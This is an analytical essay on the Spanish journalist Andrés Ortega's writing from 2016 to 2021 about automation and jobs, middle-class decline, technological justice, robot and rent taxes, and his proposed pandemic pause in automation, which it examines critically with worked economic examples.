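# Andrés Ortega on AI, automation and the future of work

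## Robots, tasks and the middle class: Ortega's starting point in 2016 and 2017

Andrés Ortega Klein (born in Madrid in 1954) is a Spanish journalist and analyst who writes about how technology changes work, politics and relations between states. According to his author page at The Globalist, an online magazine, he twice directed the policy unit in the office of Spain's prime minister, from 1994 to 1996 and from 2008 to 2011. He was a commentator and editorial writer at El País, Spain's largest daily, and its correspondent in London and Brussels, and he ran the Spanish edition of Foreign Policy from 2004 to 2008. From 2014 to 2022 he was a senior research fellow at the Elcano Royal Institute, Spain's main think tank on international affairs, where he wrote a weekly column, *Global Spectator*. He also writes for Política Exterior, Agenda Pública and elDiario.es. His father founded El País,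 and the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset was his grandfather, as Palacios (2019) noted in an interview for the Peruvian newspaper Perú21.

Ortega set out his views on automation in a book, *La imparable marcha de los robots* ("The Unstoppable March of the Robots"), which Alianza published in 2016, and in columns from 2016 and 2017 about the shrinking middle classes of Europe and the US. In 2013 two Oxford academics, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, had estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk from computers, and this figure still influenced the debate. Understanding what they measured requires distinguishing tasks from jobs.

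### Tasks and jobs

Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines or software. A task is one activity, such as checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In *AI*, Ortega (2023) calls automation "robotisation in a broad sense" and writes that he had long warned about the automation of tasks rather than jobs. By then he was also arguing that employment itself, meaning stable salaried positions, may shrink.

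A bank clerk's week might consist of ten tasks of four hours each. Suppose software takes over four of them: entering deposits, checking signatures, printing statements and balancing the till. That frees sixteen of the clerk's forty hours, but the job still exists. Whether the bank keeps all its clerks depends on demand and on what the manager does with the free time. A branch with ten such clerks now has 240 hours of human work left out of 400, enough for six people, so if business stays flat the manager can let four of them go. If cheaper service attracts enough customers for the remaining work to grow by two thirds, the branch needs all ten again. The manager could also keep everyone and fill the free hours with a new service, such as mortgage advice.

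Pay can also rise or fall. If the software took the dull part of the job and left the part that needs judgement, each clerk earns more for the bank and may be able to bargain for higher pay. If it took the part that needed training, many more people can do what remains, and wages may fall even though nobody loses a job. Bank clerks are a realistic example, since the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network, lists clerks and tellers among the jobs already disappearing in the "hollowing out of the middle", the loss of mid-paid jobs while high-paid and low-paid ones grow.

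Frey and Osborne estimated exposure, meaning what machines could technically do, and not any of these outcomes. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. An algorithm then extended those judgements to 702 US occupations, using data on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one requires. It gave each occupation a probability (0.98 for bank tellers), and the 47% is the share of US employment in occupations that scored above 0.7. The estimate leaves out the price of the software, the wages it would save, the law, and any new jobs that might appear. Telos, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, described how some headlines nevertheless reported that robots would replace 47% of the country's workers. The habit persisted in Spain, where El Correo reported in a headline that up to 38% of employment was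 in danger (cited in Lahera Sánchez, 2022).

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the estimate for the OECD, using a survey in which people in 21 countries described what they do at work. Frey and Osborne's method scores occupations rather than individual workers, so two clerks with the same job title get the same score even if one keys in payments and the other mostly talks to customers. Once Arntz and her colleagues allowed for such differences, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9%, both in the US and on average across the 21 countries.

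The 9% is not a forecast of job losses either. The clerk with four automated tasks out of ten would probably fall below the cut-off and count as safe, but the branch might still dismiss four people out of ten. If many jobs are partly exposed, many people can be made redundant even when few jobs are highly exposed.

Estimates from these years are hard to compare because they measure different things. The Inter-American Development Bank put 64.1% of occupations in Argentina and 66.4% in Uruguay at risk. It also cited an estimate that robots might take over at least 30% of the tasks in 60% of the world's jobs, or about 18% of all tasks if jobs are of equal size. Economipedia quoted both an OECD figure of 12% of Spanish employees and a trade union's prediction that machines would hold one job in four by 2020. The OECD later revised its method to include AI's capabilities, and the share of jobs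 in the most affected occupations rose from 14% to 28%. According to El Cronista, the researchers insisted that this did not mean the risk of losing a job to a machine had doubled.

### The 2016 book

Salvador Otamendi Fudio's review of Ortega's book in Nueva Revista is a useful but second-hand guide, since he mixes Ortega's arguments with his own reflections. It seems to be Otamendi who remarks that robotics is now meant to replace people, whereas earlier inventions helped them.

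By Otamendi's account, Ortega starts from the premise that machines are taking over human tasks very quickly, and draws on a wide range of studies to map where robotics stands and where it is going. On employment, Otamendi reports open questions rather than a forecast: whether new jobs will make up for the repetitive and manual ones that disappear, whether the harm will fall on people with little schooling or reach the middle classes too, and whether inequality will grow between rich economies, which can afford to adapt, and poorer ones. Otamendi gathers from the book that these questions are hard to answer and that each new product makes prediction harder.

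Ortega is firmer about preparation, warning that very few countries and companies have a comprehensive plan for the economic and social choices ahead. Spain sells some robot components but is far behind Japan. He also criticises an education system built for past economic models, with no room for newer ones such as the sharing economy.

Otamendi singles out a remedy that is odd for a book about the labour market. Ortega proposes a kind of new social contract in which people and machines cooperate until technology becomes part of us. Otamendi calls this transhumanist, after the movement to extend human abilities through technology, and expects it to please some readers and frighten others off. Ortega was still making the argument three years later, when he told Palacios that if people do not want robots to outdo them in many things, they will have to integrate robots into themselves and learn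 to work with them. His more ordinary advice was to study science, mathematics, technology and engineering, and to expect to learn and relearn throughout life.

In that 2019 interview Ortega did give numbers. He said, without naming a source, that automation would eliminate 20% to 21% of jobs. He contrasted this with the World Economic Forum's expectation that new activities would bring more jobs, and its claim that 65% of the new jobs awaiting today's primary-school pupils do not exist yet. The 65% figure is weak, because the Forum's own 2016 report on the future of jobs introduced it as "one popular estimate" and nobody can check a share of jobs that don't exist yet.

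Better schools and closer work with machines may help people early in their careers, but they do little for the four clerks the branch has just let go. They also don't settle who gets the money the bank saves. Ortega and his co-authors took up that question soon afterwards, under the name "technological justice".

### Robert Gordon's objection

All this holds only if digital technology is transforming the economy, which the American economist Robert Gordon doubts. He holds that the digital revolution changes less than steam did, and much less than electricity. A smartphone is less useful than running water, the power grid or sewers, and its battery runs out within hours if it can't be recharged.

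Miguel Otero-Iglesias, a colleague of Ortega's at Elcano, used Ortega's book to argue against Gordon in *La revolución digital y el futuro del trabajo* (2017), an essay for the magazine Letras Libres. He begins by conceding that the statistics so far support Gordon. He writes that productivity has been falling in almost all developed countries since 1970, but only its growth has slowed; output per hour is far higher than it was then. Most of his reply comes from other economists. Ryan Avent argues that great technologies take decades to show their effects, and Otero-Iglesias adds that electric light reached his parents' village in Galicia only in 1953. Diane Coyle thinks the statistics miss much of the gain when products get better and cheaper. Andy Haldane, then chief economist at the Bank of England, thought the gains were real but confined to a few leading firms.

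From Ortega he takes a description of the new industrial revolution and one striking comparison, which he uses to show that fears for jobs have substance:

| | Detroit's three largest companies, 1990 | Silicon Valley's three largest companies, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $36 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Revenue | $250 billion | $247 billion |
| Employees | 1.2 million | 137,000 |

On these figures, the technology companies took in the same nominal revenue with about a ninth of the staff. But US consumer prices rose by about 80% between 1990 and 2014, so the revenues are far from equal in real terms. Much of the hardware that Silicon Valley sells also comes from contractors in Asia, whose workers are not among the 137,000. The table doesn't show that machines caused the job losses in Detroit. It shows how much market value a company can now reach with few employees, which matters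 more for who owns the gains than for how many jobs survive.

If machines were replacing workers across the economy, output per hour should be rising fast, and Otero-Iglesias has just conceded that it is not. This is a further difficulty for the robots thesis as a whole. Haldane's explanation could resolve it, because a few companies can become much more productive while the average hardly moves. But in that case mass replacement had not happened by 2017 either. Otero-Iglesias seems to accept this. Asked whether machines will eliminate half of all jobs, he answers "not necessarily", because a machine that does certain tasks cannot always do the whole job, especially one that involves judgement or varied and delicate work. He worries instead about the transition, because machines remove the jobs of workers with little training and the new jobs require skills that they do not have.

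### The middle classes

Ortega's columns place the damage higher up the income scale, among the middle classes. In *Middle classes cut down to size*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute on 1 March 2016, he wrote that the middle classes were growing in emerging economies, though less than many people believed, but were "in free-fall" in the US and much of Europe. His main evidence is a Pew Research Center study, which found 120.8 million Americans in the middle-income group and 121.3 million above and below it combined. The middle was no longer a majority for the first time in some forty years.

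"Free-fall" overstates a decline that took more than four decades. In Pew's figures, the middle-income share of adults fell from 61% in 1971 to 50% in 2015. The upper-income share rose by seven points and the lower-income share by four, so the upper-income group accounts for most of the shift. Ortega mentions that both ends grew, but he does not say which grew more.

Ortega's wage evidence is stronger than he makes it sound. Citing the writer Martin Ford, he says that the average US assembly-line worker earned 13% less in real terms than forty years earlier, while productivity had risen by 107%. Ford's figures actually cover production and non-supervisory workers, who make up most private-sector employees. Ortega also quotes a finding by Shawn Sprague of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that American output grew by 42% between 1998 and 2013 with no increase in hours worked. Ortega thought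 this "explains a great deal". That is productivity growth of about 2.4% a year, and the period starts in a boom and ends in the aftermath of a deep recession, which by itself would hold down hours.

In the column, Ortega lists technological advances as one cause of the decline, alongside the growing share of capital relative to labour and competition from other countries. He adds three more from the economist Robert Reich: weaker trade unions, job insecurity and lost bargaining power. The financial crisis made things worse, above all for young people looking for a first job. He doesn't say how much technology or any of the other causes contributed. He is clearer about the political effects, expecting radicalism on the far right or the far left and populism of the kind that Marine Le Pen represented in France and Donald Trump in the US.

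Economists were still arguing about whether the decline was real. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The western middle classes*, another blog column, cites a finding by the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, that the western middle classes had not lost ground in the years up to 2008. The think tank also cautioned against blaming globalisation for what domestic policy might have caused. The consultancy McKinsey found that real incomes had stagnated or fallen for 65% to 70% of households in advanced economies between 2005 and 2014, a period that spanned the financial crisis. Perceived decline may matter as much for politics as actual decline. In a Spanish poll of January 2015, 47.9% of respondents felt they had dropped down the social ladder.

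Ortega returned to the subject in June 2017, after a Berlin summit of the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies. His column appeared in two versions, which differ in how far they blame technology for social division. In the longer one, the Elcano Royal Institute's *A vertical moment*, he blames both trade that was "free (rather than fair)" and technology, which was supposed to level societies but had helped to divide them. He borrows the term "great decoupling" from the German economist Dennis Snower for an economy that advances while society does not, and reports Snower's view that technological progress was about to bring a deeper decoupling than any before. The shortened version, The Globalist's *Back to the Global Vertical* (2017), omits both passages. There he writes that globalisation and an uneven recovery from the crisis had produced losers,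 and mentions technology only as a "challenge" with a "controversial impact on employment".

In both versions, the middle classes decline while a "precariat" of people in insecure work with few benefits grows, and Ortega expects the discontent of those left behind to show up in politics. He calls such "vertical" periods, when class divisions harden, the more dangerous kind. He is much less sure what to do. He endorses education and passes on the advice of Ylva Johansson, then Sweden's employment minister, to protect workers rather than jobs. The bank clerk would get help moving to a new position, but the old job would not be preserved. Several speakers in Berlin wanted more social policy of this kind. Ortega reported that a central question of the debates was which taxes would pay for it, and that no one had a real solution.

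## Sharing the gains from technology: proposals of 2017 to 2019

No one at the Berlin summit could say which taxes would fund protection for workers. That same year, Ortega took up the wider question of how to share the gains from technology between countries as well as within them. He called his answer "Justicia tecnológica" ("Technological justice") in the title of a column for elDiario.es, then developed it in two papers with much the same text. He wrote the Elcano Royal Institute's *A G20 agenda for technological justice* with Francisco Andrés, who coordinated the institute's projects office. *Technological justice*, a 2018 version for the T20 in Argentina, was written by Ortega, Andrés (cited as Pérez) and Yarik Turianskyi, who worked at the South African Institute of International Affairs.

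### Technological justice

The authors define technological justice as "a situation in which technologies don't create new social gaps and deficits" and instead help to solve problems such as poverty and sustainability. In the T20 version, they concede that this would be very hard to achieve. Hardly any technology would meet the definition if it were taken literally. The authors' example of a promising technology is M-Pesa, which lets people in Kenya and Tanzania load money onto a mobile phone and spend it, but M-Pesa opened a gap between people with phones and people without them. Because the definition doesn't specify how wide a gap may be or how long it may last, it is more useful as an aim than as a test of particular technologies.

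Others had used the term before Ortega and his co-authors. They quote Simon Trace, a former head of the development charity Practical Action, on the need to rethink how societies encourage innovation with social value. They also list a 2016 Practical Action publication on "technology justice" and a 2017 column by Martin Sandbu of the Financial Times. They claim to add an international dimension, since in their view others had mostly used the term for inequality within countries. That gives Trace too little credit, as his piece was titled *How Technological Justice Can Fight Global Poverty*.

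They also wanted the G20 to connect two of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, Goal 9 on innovation and Goal 10 on inequality. The UN agenda does not link them.

### Losing factories before growing rich

The authors' main worry is that automation will stop poor countries from becoming richer in the usual way, by making goods for export with cheap labour. Suppose, for illustration, that sewing a shirt costs 2 euros in a poor country and shipping it to Europe costs 1 euro, while a European worker would cost 12 euros. The company keeps its factory in the poor country. Then someone builds a machine that can sew the shirt anywhere for 2.50 euros. Making the shirt in Europe is now cheaper than importing it for 3 euros, so the company moves production home. The worker in the poor country loses the job despite still being cheaper than the machine, because the 0.50 euros saved on sewing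 no longer covers the shipping.

If enough factories leave or never come, the country loses industry early, which the economist Dani Rodrik calls "premature deindustrialisation". Britain and Germany moved into services after industry had made them rich, whereas many developing countries now reach their peak share of factory employment at much lower incomes. According to the Elcano paper, manufacturing peaked at no more than 15% of total employment in both Brazil and India, when income per head was below $5,000 in Brazil and below $1,000 in India. The loss matters because factories, unlike most services, can employ large numbers of people with little schooling and still raise their productivity quickly.

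Most of Rodrik's evidence comes from the decades before industrial robots could have had much effect on poor countries. He puts much of the blame on trade, since countries that opened their markets had to compete with cheaper manufactured goods from abroad, and he finds that Latin America suffered far more than Asia. A study by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, supports this explanation. As Ortega and colleagues report, manufacturing's share has fallen in the average developing economy but is at a record high for developing economies as a group, mainly because of China. One would expect this pattern if many of the factories had moved to China. Ortega and colleagues reply that without China "the problem stands". That is true, but the decline then has other causes, and robots are a future threat that could add to it.

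There is some direct evidence for the robot part. In a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO), Francesco Carbonero, Ekkehard Ernst and Enzo Weber estimate that robots reduced employment in emerging economies by 14% between 2005 and 2014, but had only a small effect in developed countries. They also find that robots in rich countries reduce offshoring, the transfer of production abroad. The study is among those collected by Görlich, Lima de Miranda and Stein-Zalai (2020) in *Economy, Employment, and Education in the Digital Age*. The 14% looks large for a decade in which few factories in emerging economies outside China had robots. Less offshoring means that companies open fewer new factories abroad, a milder change than bringing existing ones back.

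The Elcano paper predicts that robots and 3D printing will encourage companies to bring manufacturing home, especially if protectionism grows. Its authors admit that this had hardly begun, because labour was still abundant and cheap and automation was still expensive outside the car and electronics industries. One well-known attempt failed soon afterwards. In 2019 Adidas announced that it would close its two highly automated shoe factories, one in Germany and one near Atlanta, and use the technology at its suppliers in Asia.

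### The country figures

Both papers cite UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, for the claim that automation "could destroy two thirds of the jobs in the developing world". The Elcano paper adds that 77% of jobs in China, 69% in India, 57% on average across the OECD and 47% in the US are at high risk. It gives no source for these figures, and the T20 version leaves them out.

All of these figures measure exposure to automation. UNCTAD took its two-thirds figure from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*, which estimated how many jobs machines could do "from a purely technological standpoint". The World Bank added that low wages and slow adoption would soften the effect, and published a second, lower set of estimates to allow for the delay. The figures for China, India and the OECD appeared in a 2016 report by Citi and the Oxford Martin School, which also used World Bank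 data. The 47% is Frey and Osborne's estimate for the US. The World Bank had applied their scores for American occupations to other countries, so a tailor in Delhi gets the same score as a tailor in Ohio.

This weakens a point the authors make in passing. They write that UNCTAD's forecasts "coincide" with those of Frey and his colleagues at Oxford, as if the two groups had reached the same result independently. The forecasts agree because they share a method and much of the data. A different method gives a very different result, at least for rich countries. The 57% for the OECD is more than six times the 9% that Arntz and her colleagues found across 21 OECD countries in the same year.

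Exposure also fits the argument badly. In the shirt example, the poor country loses its factory because a machine has become worth buying in Europe. The number of jobs a machine could do in China is a poor guide to whether that will happen. Companies have the least reason to install machines in places with high exposure and low wages.

In both papers, the authors write that, according to the ILO, the world needs more than 300 million new jobs a year to meet the UN goals by 2030. That figure cannot be right, because over twelve years it would come to 3.6 billion jobs, more than the whole world had in 2018. Their other ILO figure, 40 million a year to keep up with population growth, is plausible.

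### Africa

The T20 version also includes evidence against its own thesis. Drawing on a talk that Grace Obado gave in Madrid in 2017, Ortega and colleagues argue that Africa can now take part freely in an industrial revolution for the first time, because it spent the first under the slave trade, the second under colonisation and the third building new states. They add that the internet could contribute $300 billion to Africa's GDP by 2025 if it spread as fast as mobile phones had. The estimate comes from a 2013 McKinsey report, *Lions go digital*, although their footnote cites a McKinsey report about the US.

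Obado shows that Africa has an opportunity, but not that it will provide many jobs. The Elcano paper estimates 20 to 30 million jobs a year in the digital economy, compared with the 30 million a year that Africa needs for its young people. To reach that estimate, digital companies would have to employ most of the continent's new workers, which no rich country's digital sector has come close to doing. The authors also warn that automation could reduce the number of jobs.

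They also note that Africa invests only 0.1% of GDP in research, and leading countries such as Kenya about 1%, compared with 3% to 4% in most developed economies. The figure for developed economies is too high, since the OECD average was then a little under 2.5%, but the gap is wide even with the lower figure.

### Remedies, and "people, not jobs"

The proposals include more open-source technology, freer circulation of knowledge, and tax incentives for inventions that help people but don't make enough money to attract investors. They also include international exchanges for technology students, modelled on Europe's Erasmus programme, and retraining for workers whose tasks machines take over. Other proposals are for countries to close their energy deficits, support women in technology and make more goods for their own consumers. Partnerships between governments and companies would fund much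 of this, with the state taking the early risks, as it did with the internet and GPS.

Producing for local consumers addresses the problem best. If a shirt's buyers live in the same country as the factory, shirts made by machine in Europe would carry the added cost of shipping, so the local worker keeps the advantage. But poor countries have small markets, which is why they turned to exports. Open access to technology helps a country catch up but does not restore the value of cheap labour.

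Unlike many reports from those years, the two papers argue that "education cannot be the solution to everything" and that governments must also pursue job creation. This is a sensible correction, because a retrained worker still needs an employer, but the papers don't describe any job-creation policies.

Both lists end with the aim "to protect people, not jobs", which the authors credit to Emmanuel Macron. It is close to Ylva Johansson's advice in Berlin, which meant helping workers to move from one job to the next. The T20 version explains that the aim means protecting people's livelihoods, "even if the concept of work and employment changes". This explanation allows for a future in which there may be no next job in the usual sense, in which case protection would have to include an income from another source. However, a few lines earlier the authors set aside the best-known proposal for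 such an income.

The G20 leaders moved in the same general direction as the brief when they met in Buenos Aires at the end of 2018. Digital Watch reported in *G20 nations stressed digital transformation and the future of work* that their options included supporting people during transitions, making social protection portable between jobs and securing tax systems. Many groups were urging the same things, so it is impossible to say whether the brief had any influence.

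### Robot taxes, basic income and rents

Ortega and his co-authors deal with tax in three sentences and give no reasons for their views. They call robot taxes and universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, "not workable at a global level". They write that taxing rents "seems more appropriate" and that governments should study new ways of securing revenue.

A worldwide basic income would cost far more than rich countries have ever agreed to send to poor ones. Even $2 a day for 7.6 billion people would have cost about $5.5 trillion in 2018, more than 6% of the world's output and over thirty times all official development aid. A worldwide robot tax would need every industrial country to join, because any country that stayed out would attract the factories. These countries would also have to agree on a definition of a robot.

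Rebecca Christie, a fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, shows how hard this last step is in *Do robots dream of paying taxes?* (2021). A drinks machine with a robotic arm may replace a seller, and a washing machine replaces a servant, but she would tax neither. She suggests that a searchable database should not count as a robot, while a neural network that screens mortgage applications might. Tax inspectors would have to make that distinction thousands of times, and companies would design their software to avoid the tax.

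Economic rent is profit above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, and it often comes from market power. For example, if a firm invests 100 million euros, needs a return of 5 million a year and earns 20 million, its rent is 15 million. A 40% tax on that rent takes 6 million and leaves the firm with 14 million, far more than it needs, so it still invests. A second firm that also invests 100 million but expects to earn only 5.1 million would pay 40,000 euros in rent tax, and it would go ahead too.

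A robot tax, by contrast, raises the cost of every robot, however profitable its owner is. Suppose each firm spends 60 million of its 100 million on robots and the tax is 10%. Each investment now costs 106 million and must earn 5.3 million to be worthwhile. The first firm is barely affected, but the second drops its plan, so society loses the investment and collects no tax from it.

Research on robot taxes mostly supports the authors' choice. In *Taxing robots?*, a policy brief for an EU research project, Hötte and Theodorakopoulos (2021) found no evidence that automation had reduced tax revenue, and no clear evidence that taxes had caused excessive automation in Europe. They did find some evidence that automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital. But they argue that robots are conceptually no different from other capital, so governments could get the same result by properly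 enforcing existing taxes on capital. Their evidence is European and predates generative AI, so it cannot show what would happen if automation became much faster.

Others still support the measures that Ortega and his colleagues rejected, at least within one country. The Spanish economist Fuenmayor (2025) points out that income tax and social security depend on wages. He would replace the lost revenue with a robot tax and support displaced workers with a basic income. Sandbu, whose 2017 column both papers list among their references, also favours basic income. He argued that recipients would spend the money and so create demand for jobs, according to an April 2017 report by BIEN, the international network that promotes the idea. Neither argument directly contradicts Ortega and his colleagues, who said only that such schemes would not work globally. Christie takes a middle position. She would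 use "robot tax" as a rallying concept for temporary, targeted levies that would pay for retraining or early retirement but raise far too little to support everyone.

The authors don't consider that their fear about factories is also an argument for robot taxes. A 25% tax on the European sewing machine would raise its cost to about 3.13 euros a shirt, so the factory would stay in the poor country. A rent tax would not keep it there. But few European governments would make shirts more expensive for their own voters to protect jobs abroad.

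### Can governments find the rent?

The example assumed that everyone knows the firm needs 5 million. If its business is risky and investors require 10 million, the rent falls from 15 million to 10 million. A company that funded four projects, three of which failed, will say that the profit on the fourth only pays for the losses. Spending on research, software or a brand makes the calculation harder, because nobody agrees on what such investments are worth. Norway has taxed its oil rents at high rates for decades, but oil fields can't be moved abroad, whereas a technology company can transfer ownership of its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay it royalties, so that the rent appears there.

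A rent tax also misses some of the people the authors want to help. If competition forces the bank in the earlier example to pass its savings on to customers through lower fees, there is no rent to tax, even though four clerks have lost their jobs. But a drug company with a valuable patent and no robots would pay a lot. The tax is a reasonable way to raise money, but not specifically from automation.

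The nearest thing to a global rent tax is the minimum corporate tax that countries negotiated at the OECD. When Christie wrote in October 2021, 139 countries were discussing a 15% rate and all but nine had accepted it. The EU, Britain and Japan, among others, began to apply the tax in 2024 to groups with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros. It exempts profit equal to a percentage of payroll and of physical assets such as machinery, and that percentage will fall to 5% by 2033. If the firm in the example belonged to such a group and had put its whole 100 million into machinery, the exemption for assets at 5% would be 5 million. Ignoring payroll, the tax would apply to the other 15 million of profit, which is exactly the rent. In a country with no corporate tax, the firm would owe 2.25 million.

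So countries have agreed on something close to what Ortega and his co-authors wanted, but at a low rate. The participating countries weakened the agreement in January 2026, when they agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies, which include most of the largest technology firms, from the two main charging rules. Other countries can still top up the tax on profits these groups report in their territory. This matters for justice between countries, because the rents from technology mostly appear in rich countries and tax havens. The two papers do not say which governments should receive the revenue from a rent tax, or whether countries that lose their factories should get a share.

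### The social compact of 2019

Ortega wrote a brief for the 2019 T20 in Japan with three Elcano colleagues, Miguel Otero-Iglesias, Federico Steinberg and Francisco Andrés. The brief, *Technology Can Help To Right Technology's Social Wrongs*, proposes "a new social compact for digitalisation". A social compact, or social contract, is the understanding between citizens, companies and the state about who works, who pays and who gets protection. In the 2016 book, Ortega's new social contract was between people and machines.

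Stein-Zalai and Görlich (2020), in *Social Cohesion and the State*, summarise the brief under four headings: technology for social good, educational technology at different stages of life, a digital tax to raise public revenue, and "a plurality of actors". Educational technology is the "central element". The brief suggests special funds to help people adapt to digitalisation and large public-private partnerships to train and retrain them. To pay for this, the G20 countries would adopt a common framework for taxing the revenues of large digital corporations.

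This brief makes education central, a year after Ortega and his co-authors had warned that it could not solve everything. The proposed tax has also changed. If "revenues" means turnover, as in the 3% digital tax that France adopted in 2019, it is very different from a tax on rents. A company with sales of 200 million euros would owe 6 million whether it made a profit of 20 million or 5 million, and in the second case the tax would leave it with a loss. But turnover is much easier to measure than rent, and harder to move to a tax haven if each country taxes sales to its own residents.

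Ortega and his colleagues write that rethinking the social contract would also be an answer to populism, because it would take account of people who feel left behind by technological progress, globalisation and the long-term effects of the crisis. Ortega had made a similar connection in his columns on the middle classes. There is some evidence for the link between technology and populism. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in 2018 that support for Donald Trump rose more in parts of the US with more industrial robots.

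Training may not win such voters back. Trade unions were also talking about a new social contract that year, but the L20 (2019), which represents them at the G20, complained in its statement to the G20 that a small elite was driving digitalisation by capturing data and networks. People who see the problem that way want more say over how companies use technology, which a course in digital skills does not give them. Dennis Snower, whose idea of a "great decoupling" Ortega had borrowed in 2017, came closer to addressing their complaint in his own proposal for a new social contract. He wanted automatic stabilisers to reduce inequalities of economic power whenever they arise.

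## The proposed pause in automation during the pandemic, 2020 and 2021

The social compact of 2019 relied on training, which takes time and helps only if employers are hiring. In the spring of 2020, lockdowns put millions of people out of work within weeks. On 13 July, the Elcano Royal Institute published a more drastic idea from Ortega and Federico Steinberg, an economist who had also worked on the compact. In *Por una pausa temporal vinculada al COVID-19 en la automatización* (2020) ("For a temporary pause in automation linked to COVID-19"), they proposed that firms slow their adoption of replacing technology, which does a task in place of a worker. Firms would keep adopting augmenting technology, which makes workers more productive or does things no human can.

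The pause would last about two years, until the economy had returned to its earlier level. This fitted the forecasts reported by Funcas (2020), a Spanish research foundation, which found that many forecasters thought Spain's GDP was unlikely to regain its 2019 level before the last quarter of 2022. The authors insisted that the pause should be "agreed, not imposed". Governments, employers and unions would negotiate it in each country, and internationally at the ILO, where all three have a vote. The G20 would support it and the World Trade Organization would help coordinate it. Recovery funds would meanwhile pay for retraining, some of it through open online courses.

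### The reasoning

The argument starts from a prediction by the Nobel laureate Esther Duflo, who had told El País that because people could fall ill, managers and shareholders would favour automation, to the detriment of workers. Carl Benedikt Frey expected customers to prefer automated services to face-to-face contact for some time, which would make this easier. The economist Richard Baldwin thought that firms and workers had gone through perhaps ten years of digital change in a few months.

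Many others had the same worry. APEC's *COVID-19, 4IR and the Future of Work* (2020), a brief from the forum of Pacific Rim economies, predicted that firms would look into automation as elderly workers and those with existing illnesses withdrew from work. APEC's summary of the brief added that machines would protect firms from liability to their workers.

Ortega and Steinberg accept that the total number of jobs may still rise. But like Otero-Iglesias in 2017, they doubt that workers who lose out to machines can take the new jobs, which would leave those workers to choose between lower pay and unemployment. They warn that mass unemployment would do lasting harm and strengthen populism, as it had after 2008, and again rely on Frey's research linking automation to populist votes. They also repeat the worry that factories will leave poor countries, and add that automated factories would create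 few jobs in rich countries.

The proposed pause seems to conflict with their long-term view, borrowed from Macron, that people come before jobs. They reply that the recession is an exception. In normal times, a cashier who loses a job to a machine can retrain and look for another, but in July 2020 hardly anyone was hiring, so protecting the person meant keeping the job for a while. They would therefore apply the pause mainly where low-skilled workers compete with robots. This is compatible with their long-term view as long as the pause actually ends.

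In September the engineer Julián Estévez Sanz argued the opposite in *La pandemia de COVID-19 resucita el miedo a la robotización*, writing that robotising is not easy but that not doing it may be worse in the long run (Sanz, 2020). A two-year limit keeps the harm from delay fairly small, at least for a firm whose foreign competitors also wait.

### Can anyone tell the two kinds of technology apart?

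Suppose ten people at a bank answer 1,000 customer questions a week. Each question takes 24 minutes, which fills their combined 400-hour week. The bank buys a chatbot that drafts every reply, and staff need only 12 minutes to check and send it. A person still deals with every customer, so the chatbot is augmenting technology and the pause would allow it. But the work now takes 200 hours, and five people can do it.

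Then the bank changes a setting so that the chatbot answers half of the questions by itself, and staff handle the other 500 as before, at 24 minutes each. This is replacing technology, which the pause is meant to slow. The work again takes 200 hours. Either way, five jobs are at risk, and enough extra demand would save them, as with the branch clerks. A negotiator who knows which kind of chatbot the bank has bought still can't tell how many people will keep their jobs.

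The same technology can also help some workers and replace others. Executives surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2016 *Future of Jobs Report* expected robotics and autonomous transport to raise employment in architecture and engineering by 4.49% a year but reduce it in manufacturing and production by 0.83% a year.

Ortega and Steinberg concede only in passing that distinguishing replacing technology from augmenting technology "is not always possible", although the proposed pause depends on doing so. They name textiles and banking as sectors with replacing technology, but say only that augmenting technology has many applications.

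Spain already had a policy that avoided the problem. Under its furlough scheme, the ERTE, a firm could suspend contracts or cut hours while the state paid workers 70% of their usual wage base, up to a cap. The scheme supported more than three million people at its peak in spring 2020. Firms that used it because of the pandemic agreed to keep their staff for six months after reopening. Under this rule, the bank could install any chatbot as long as it didn't dismiss anyone. The paper does not discuss furlough, though the scheme had been running for four months and served much the same purpose.

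### Keeping a voluntary agreement

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot would save each of two rival banks 2 million euros a year, and a bank that installed it alone would also take business worth 1 million from the other. A bank that breaks the pause while its rival keeps it gains 3 million. If the rival has already broken it, installing the chatbot too turns a loss of 1 million into a gain of 2 million. Either way, a bank is 3 million better off breaking the pause, so an agreement without inspections or fines would probably not last.

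The banks don't have much reason to sign. If both keep the pause, neither gains anything, and if both break it, each gains 2 million, unless competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. Employers would want something in return, and the proposal includes publicly funded training. That might persuade a firm that is short of skilled staff, but it gives a firm that wants fewer staff little reason to agree.

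The training money would also have arrived late. EU leaders agreed on the recovery fund a week after the paper appeared, and Spain received its first payment in August 2021, when more than half of the two years had passed.

An announced pause could also prompt firms to rush to buy robots before it began. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reported in *WR report all time high with half a million robots installed* (2022) that robot installations in Italy rose by 65% in 2021, partly because companies bought early to beat a cut in tax credits. China's participation would have mattered even more, because it installed just over half of the world's new industrial robots that year. A pause without China would have left out most of those robots, and factories elsewhere would have fallen behind their Chinese competitors.

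No government appears to have adopted the pause, and neither did the ILO. The paper came out at an unlucky time, four days after the end of the ILO's online summit on work and the pandemic, which was reported in Caribbean News Global's *ILO Global Summit Highlights*. In its concept note for the summit, the ILO (2020) recalled its members' 2019 commitment to "a human-centred approach to the future of work". Many policies would be compatible with that commitment, including a pause.

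Several governments did the reverse and subsidised investment in machines. The IFR (2021) expected a "massive tax incentive" to help modernise British factories and a South Korean investment programme to increase spending on machinery. It also reported that Britain's food and drink industry nearly doubled its robot installations in 2020, from 155 to 304, during a severe labour shortage caused by travel restrictions and Brexit. A pause should probably have exempted those robots, because stopping them would have protected few workers when the factories were already short of staff.

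### Jobs and robots after 2020

Employment recovered without the pause. Spain had 19.97 million people in work at the end of 2019 and 18.6 million in the second quarter of 2020, when most furloughed workers were counted as employed. By the third quarter of 2021, employment had passed its late-2019 level, before output did. The authors had feared that the economy would recover faster than employment.

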